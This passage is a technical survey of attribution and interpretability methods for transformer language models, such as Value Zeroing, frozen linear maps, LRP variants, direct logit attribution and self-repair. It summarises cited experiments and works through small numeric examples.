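*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) tested scores that aren't computed for a specific target output. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, measures how much position i depends on token j within one layer. It sets token j's value vector to zero in each attention head, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at position i. The score is the cosine distance between the original and recomputed outputs.

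Value Zeroing holds less of the model fixed than the frozen linear map does. It fixes the attention weights but recomputes the feed-forward block and the normalization. The score has no sign and no target class, so it belongs with the norm-based scores, although it measures a change in direction rather than a length.

Mohebbi and colleagues took 4,276 BLiMP sentences and hid the word whose form depends on the cue. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the hidden word is "do" and the cue is "pictures". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning on half of the sentences. They then checked how highly each method scored the cue at the hidden position in each layer. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The norm of the attention output did much better, but adding the residual connection and LayerNorm made the cue seem unimportant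 again. We would expect this if the residual connection gives most of the score to the hidden position itself. Value Zeroing ranked the cue higher than the other methods of this kind in all layers.

They added two checks. First, they trained a classifier to tell from the hidden position's vector whether the cue was singular or plural, and compared its success in each layer with the cue's score there. Second, they replaced one word at a time with an unknown token, recorded how much the probability of the correct form fell, and compared these drops with the scores combined over all layers. The table gives the Spearman correlations for BERT before fine-tuning.

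| Score | With the classifier's success | With the fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Norms with residual connection and LayerNorm | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value Zeroing comes first in both columns, but even its correlation with the fall in probability is weak. GlobEnc's correlation is zero, although its scores agreed closely with gradient saliency on film reviews. The fall in probability depends on which two verb forms are in competition, and none of these scores uses that information.

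The gradient methods highlighted the cue only in early layers, and gradient × input had a correlation of −0.96 with the classifier. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that gradients are unreliable for studying individual layers. But the gradients may be accurate. Once attention has copied the cue's number to the hidden position, the prediction no longer depends on what remains at the cue's own position, so the gradient there should be small in late layers.

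### Planted evidence in larger models

BERT and GPT-2 are small by current standards, and in natural text we rarely know which words determine the answer. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which a single example settles the rule. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both doubling the letters and adding two. Only "vvv", which becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then complete "i". The correct answer is "iii", and the foil is "ii", which doubling would give.

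The experiments covered six models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 27B, with prompts of 10, 50 or 100 examples. The models were fine-tuned on each task, wrong answers were discarded, and the scores of the tokens in each example were added up. The scoring methods were contrastive versions of gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure, along with integrated gradients and attention weights.

Erasure generally worked best. Ye and colleagues call this somewhat obvious, since the task can't be solved without the decisive example. Among the other methods, plain gradient norm often beat integrated gradients and attention weights. No method was reliable across tasks and models, and the gradient-based ones generally became less accurate as the models grew. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up one pair, such as "g" and "3", from a list in the prompt. Adding a foil therefore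 doesn't guarantee that a score will find the evidence. The experiment didn't include contribution norms or the inner-product score, so its results don't show how the three scores rank in larger models.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses long prompts with facts planted among distractors. The model must retrieve two, four or eight planted values, and the test measures how many of them appear among the 10% of input tokens with the highest scores. The test ranks tokens by the positive part of their scores, so it gives no credit for identifying a token that worked against the answer.

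*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested the opposite case, where the decisive change is a missing word. It scored internal features of a language model instead of tokens, using pairs of texts that differed by one known piece of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 at locating inserted sentiment and 0.52 at locating deleted sentiment.

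### When the model uses a different word

A low rank for the cue word may be correct, because the model may have found the answer another way. In "Many people have", the verb is plural because its subject is "people", but "many" indicates the plural just as well. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of Yin and Neubig's sets for this reason. Mohebbi and colleagues describe their cue words as the only indicators of the correct form, yet one of their examples is "Many teenagers were helping themselves". The cue is "teenagers", but "many" and "were" are plural too.

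The labels are sometimes doubtful. In "Even these trucks have often slowed", Yin and Neubig's rule labels "even" as the reason for preferring "often" to "ever". But "ever" is wrong here because it normally needs a word like "not" before it, and the sentence has none. No token can represent that missing word. On this set, ALTI-Logit scored 0.42 for GPT-2 Small, below the 0.60 of random scores, and gradient norm scored 0.79. With labels like this, these results are weak evidence about which method is better.

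A high rank can also be misleading. Rare words tend to have longer vectors, so a subject noun may rank above "the" and "of" by norm even if it has no effect on the model's answer. Sentences with a second noun of the opposite grammatical number are a better check for this than sentences with only one noun.

The most direct remedy is to establish which words the model uses before scoring them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant artificial shortcut words in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and only then check where each method ranks them. Researchers can check an existing model by changing its input. When Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out "pictures" in "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus", fine-tuned BERT lost almost all its confidence in "were". The gradient methods tended to highlight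 "hat", so the mistake here is clearly in the scores.

Ferrando and colleagues had similar support for their results on the sentences about names. Earlier researchers had intervened in GPT-2 Small and found heads that copy the correct name to the output, and ALTI-Logit assigned large contributions to that name in the same layers. Ferrando and colleagues also compared GPT-2 XL's correct answers with its mistakes. When the model chose the wrong form, the cue words tended to add less to the correct form's lead over it, as expected if the scores reflect the model's behavior rather than the rules of grammar.

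## What all three scores miss

All three scores hold the attention weights, normalization scales and activation ratios fixed, although in the real model these depend on the tokens. A word can therefore determine the output by changing one of these values, and none of the scores measures that effect.

### A word that only directs attention

Suppose a model must repeat one of two cities. The prompt is "Paris Tokyo first", so the right answer is "Paris". The model has three hidden dimensions and one attention head, with no residual connection or normalization. It makes its prediction at the last word, which supplies the query and so determines how much attention each position gets. Before the softmax, the attention scores are 2.08 for "Paris" and 0 for the other two words. Their exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, which gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

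The head's matrix W maps the embedding of "Paris" to (5, 0, 0), "Tokyo" to (0, 5, 0), and "first" to the zero vector. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1, 0) for "Tokyo".

| Word | Attention weight | Contribution vector | Contrastive score, "Paris" against "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.8 | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Tokyo | 0.1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 |
| first | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

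The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.971. If we replace "first" with "second" and the two cities swap attention weights, the probability falls to 0.029. The last word decides the answer, but its contribution vector is zero, so its norm, inner-product, class-specific and contrastive scores are all zero. The norm of its token block isn't zero, because each block here is the attention weight times W. But this norm is the same for "first" and "Tokyo", and it wouldn't change if "first" had no effect on the other weights.

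The ordinary gradient does include effects on the attention weights. If the attention scores are proportional to the embedding of "first", gradient × input gives that word 2.5 logits in favour of "Paris". This works only while the softmax responds to small changes. With an attention score of 10 for "Paris" instead of 2.08, the same calculation gives "first" 0.007 logits, although replacing it with "second" would still reverse the answer.

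A token's key can also draw attention away from other tokens. If a separator takes 80% of a head's attention and adds a zero vector, deleting it multiplies the other tokens' attention weights by five. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator adds short vectors, which is close to this case.

### A word that only changes the scale

Normalization has a similar effect. Suppose token P supplies (3, 0) and token M supplies (0, 4) to a final RMSNorm with gains of 1, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for class 1 and (−1, 0) for the other class. The norm divides (3, 4) by 3.54, which gives logits of 0.85 and −0.85 and a probability of 0.845 for class 1. Without M, the norm would divide (3, 0) by 2.12, and the probability would rise to 0.944.

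M makes the model less confident, but its class-specific and contrastive scores are zero because both classes have zero weight on the second dimension. The norm and the inner product both rank M above P because M's vector is longer, but neither shows that M lowered the model's confidence.

A token can also score high even though removing it has no effect. If two tokens supply (1.5, 0) each, each accounts for half the difference between the logits and has a contrastive score of 1.41. Removing either one changes nothing, because the normalization restores the output to its full length.

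Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for this effect. Let S be the normalization scale before a removal and S′ the scale after it, and let Δd be the change in what the removed part adds to the logit, measured at the old scale. If nothing else in the model responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δd

For the two equal tokens, S/S′ is 2, the logit of class 1 is 1.41 and Δd is −0.71, so the two terms cancel.

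Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, not tokens. They looked at the 2% of positions where one head in Pythia-160M added most to the correct token's logit. The scale fell at all of these positions when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and at 91% of them when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. Across several models, the change in scale alone made up for around 30% of what a removed head had added. They present this figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement, because the amounts varied greatly between positions.

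### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Atad and colleagues do make a claim about inputs other than the one that supplied the frozen values. Their Proposition 1 concerns the error of the frozen map when the embeddings change from X to X + ε:

error ≤ ‖T‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

F is the real model, T is the full frozen map, and ‖T‖ is its spectral norm. The last term is the distance the model's output moves, which is also the exact error of ignoring ε and predicting the original output F(X). Since the other term can't be negative, the proposition never guarantees a smaller error than that.

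The proof shows why the bound is so loose. With its bias terms, the frozen map is exact at X, so its prediction for the new input is F(X) + Tε. The distance from this prediction to F(X + ε) is at most the length of Tε plus the distance from F(X) to F(X + ε). This argument assumes only that the map is exact at X. If we reverse the sign of every entry of T and adjust the biases to keep the map exact at X, the norm stays the same, so the proposition also covers a map that predicts every change in the opposite direction. The bound is smallest when T is all zeros, even though the map then predicts no change for any ε.

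Atad and colleagues also bound ‖T‖ using the model's weights, but the bound grows quickly with depth. Each attention block contributes a factor of up to

√L × Σ_h ‖W_h‖ + 1

where L is the number of tokens. For a text of 128 tokens, if the norms of a layer's heads add up to just 1, the factor is 12.3. Over 12 layers, these factors alone multiply to about 12 trillion.

A single GELU neuron shows that the frozen map can do worse than predicting no change. At an input of −1, the neuron's output is −0.159, so the frozen ratio of output to input is 0.159. Raising the input to −0.9 lowers the real output by 0.007, because GELU slopes downward there. The frozen ratio predicts a rise of 0.016, so its error is more than three times that of predicting no change. The Jacobian of the unpatched model would predict the correct direction, and for a smooth model its error shrinks faster than the input change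 does. The frozen map generally lacks this property because it is the Jacobian of the patched model.

### Predicting answers for new words

An experiment on Pythia-1B gives better evidence that the map carries over to other inputs. Atad and colleagues used relations such as occupation to workplace, which links "teacher" to "school" and "doctor" to "hospital". For each relation, they computed the frozen map, including biases, on three examples, each preceded by the other two as demonstrations. They then averaged the three maps, applied the average to new subjects, and measured how often its top word matched the full model's prediction.

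They compared this with a method by Hernandez and colleagues, which builds a linear map from the ordinary Jacobian with respect to the subject. The frozen map was more accurate on most relations, averaged over six random choices of examples. On some relations, such as guessing a typical age from an occupation, neither method did much better than chance.

This tests prediction, because the model had not processed the new subjects when the frozen values were recorded. But the conditions were favourable, because Atad and colleagues kept only examples of the most common token length and only test items whose correct answer was among the model's 20 most likely tokens. They also applied the rival method to input embeddings, which makes the comparison like for like. Hernandez and colleagues had designed that method for hidden states in the middle of the network, so the comparison doesn't show how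 well it can perform.

A map with the wrong local slope beat one built from the Jacobian, possibly because replacing a word is a large change. For a neuron with no bias, the frozen ratio gives a line through the current point and the origin, so it is also exact when the neuron's input is zero. The tangent is most accurate only close to the current point. The test used averaged maps and whole embeddings, so it doesn't show whether an individual token's score predicts the effect of changing that token.

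### Comparison with leaving one token out

Leave-one-out attribution directly measures each token's effect on the output by removing one token at a time. This takes one run per token, so researchers have looked for methods that approximate the result in a single backward pass. One family of such methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant.

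*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines why LRP approximates leave-one-out poorly. The difficulty arises where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as attention does with weights and values. A recent variant, AttnLRP, gives each factor half the credit. Linear layers pose no special difficulty, since LRP divides a sum in proportion to its terms, much as the frozen map does.

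You et al. used the product of 2, 3 and 4 to show that AttnLRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, then the result by 4, AttnLRP gives 12 of the output of 24 to the 4 and splits the rest equally between the 2 and the 3. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both networks, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

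They then trained two image classifiers that differed only in this respect. Both used attention without a softmax, so multiplying queries, keys and values in either order gives the same result. The two networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. A method can therefore pass the consistency test and still fail to predict the effect of removing an input.

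The softmax adds two more errors. When all attention scores are zero, the softmax still produces positive weights, and LRP passes credit back through them as if they were evidence. AttnLRP also replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the current input, which can't capture the large change caused by removing a token. To measure the effect of these errors, You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the credit through the values. They tested both on BERT, with short film reviews from SST and long ones from IMDB.

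| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Holding attention fixed helped considerably on SST, mostly in the middle and later layers, but hardly at all on IMDB. You et al. suggest this is because longer texts contain more words that overlap in meaning.

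The frozen linear map treats attention as CP-LRP does, so the half-and-half split and the linear approximation of the softmax don't affect it. Once we have decided which factors to freeze, the order of multiplication doesn't affect it either. But which factors we freeze greatly affects the scores. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, a frozen map gives all 24 to the one number left free and nothing to the other two, whereas leave-one-out gives all three the same score. The word "first" in the example above corresponds to a frozen factor, as does the gate of a SwiGLU neuron under Golden's rule.

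CP-LRP is the method in this experiment most similar to the class-specific score, so its results suggest what to expect from that score. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in leave-one-out scores, and one of 0.26 for about 7%. Queries and keys may still be important, because the improvement from freezing shows only that AttnLRP's way of crediting them gives worse scores than leaving them out.

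In the example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 72 but the output is 24, so no additive score can match them exactly. You et al. studied only BERT and small attention networks, so the size of this gap in larger language models is still unknown.

### Later layers that erase earlier ones

Another problem with direct logit attribution is that it measures a component's effect on a logit as if the component's output reached the last layer unchanged. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head whose output does change before the last layer.

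The head is in the first layer of a small four-layer language model. Almost all of its output stays in the hidden state until the third layer's attention block, after which only about 12% remains. Six of that layer's eight heads write in the opposite direction and together cancel a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted that output from what the six heads read as values. About 91% of the output survived after this change, so the cancellation depended on the six heads reading it.

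Direct logit attribution gives the first head a large positive effect and the six others a large negative one. On average, the six cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect on the gap between the model's top two candidates. That apparent effect can be misleading. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head appears to raise the score of "bottom" relative to "top". But its apparent effect stayed about the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so it can't have been using the prompt to find the answer.

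Tracing the split back to input tokens avoids much of this problem. If token j causes the first head to write a vector v, and later heads read v and write −0.9v, the token block T_j includes both paths, so c_j contains only the remaining 0.1v. Most of the erasure that Janiak and colleagues measured passes through the values, and the frozen map includes that path.

The cancellation may span several tokens, though. The first head's effect hardly depends on its input, so it probably writes nearly the same vector at many positions. A later head could then cancel the copy at one position by reading the copy at another. The tokens that produced the first copy would be assigned v, and those that produced the second would be assigned −0.9v. These contributions would add up correctly, but each token would get a large score for a vector that mostly cancels before the output. The experiment doesn't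 show which positions the erasing heads read from, so how often this happens is unknown.

Partial erasure appears to be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the hidden state on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The paper found no such pattern in GPT-2 or the Phi models, so earlier work on GPT-2 may understate the problem.

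Feed-forward blocks, like attention, take part in this correction. When a neuron erases a vector, the result for each token depends on how the frozen map divides the neuron's output. If several tokens drive the neuron, they share its negative output, even those that contributed nothing to the erased vector.

### Later layers that compensate for a removal

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported that language models can recover from the loss of a component. Using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its effect on the predicted word. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that word's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost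 logit.

McGrath and colleagues used a small model to distinguish compensation from erasure. Its output is y = x + f, where x is the component to be removed and normally equals u. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In compensation, f is 0 when x is present and u when x is removed, so y is always u. Removing x doesn't change y in either case. A frozen split gives x a net contribution of 0 in erasure, which matches the result of removing it. In compensation, it attributes the whole output to x, because f is 0 when the model runs normally.

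When a component is removed, later components can appear to compensate for the loss when they have only stopped erasing its output. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the second one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Direct logit attribution credits the first component with x, so the later component seems to have made up the other 0.7x. An attribution that included both the direct path and the path through the later component would give the first component 0.3x.

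Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They changed this signal gradually from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting it, and measured how later components responded. The responses of 68 of the 81 components followed a straight line, whereas backups that switch on when something is missing should show a jump. Of those 68, 52 worked against the main neurons even in the intact model, and weakening the main neurons also weakened this opposition.

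A linear map can represent a constant opposition of this kind, so these results are encouraging for frozen maps. The match isn't exact, because the slope of a neuron's response can differ from its frozen ratio, as in the GELU example. Ahmad and colleagues chose their components for their connection to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. They found that changes in normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%, but the tasks and measurements differ too much to say which is more typical.

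Other evidence suggests that real backups exist too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so, as expected from constant opposition. Backup heads contributed more after a full removal, but not when only the direct path to them from the retrieval heads was cut, so something other than that path must have prompted the increase. A score computed from the intact run can't measure this response, because it happens only after heads are removed.

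These experiments removed internal components, whereas deleting a word changes the input. The model then processes the new text from the start, and the remaining words may supply the same information as the deleted one. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) comes closer to word deletion. It studies how models recover from corrupted inputs and tests whether the recovery depends on particular attention heads.

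### Describing what happened

Researchers who hold parts of a model fixed can reply that their scores describe the computation that took place, not what would have happened otherwise. McGrath and colleagues defend a fixed normalization scale because it is the scale the model actually used on that input. In the example with the two cities, the output did consist of 80% of one transformed embedding and 10% of another. On this view, a word like "first" gets a score of zero because it supplied none of the output, and its role in choosing the source is a separate question.

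Even if we accept the reply to the charge that the scores are wrong, they are incomplete. The model also computed the attention weights from queries and keys, but the frozen map records only the result. As we have seen, the description is also not unique. Nor does the reply justify reading a score as the effect of deleting a word, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues had already shown to be unsafe for other additive methods.

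Interventions don't settle every question about responsibility. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant if the model fully compensates for its removal, or whether it is important but has a backup. They also warn that an intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce. McGrath and colleagues suggest borrowing from the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused an outcome in a particular case, even if something else would have caused it otherwise.

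One can also combine the frozen map with an intervention by replacing a word and running the new text through both the patched model and the real one. The patched model keeps the frozen values from the original text. Changing "first" to "second" leaves the probability of "Paris" at 0.971 in the patched model but lowers it to 0.029 in the real one. The attention weights are the only quantity frozen in the patched model, so the word's entire effect passes through them.
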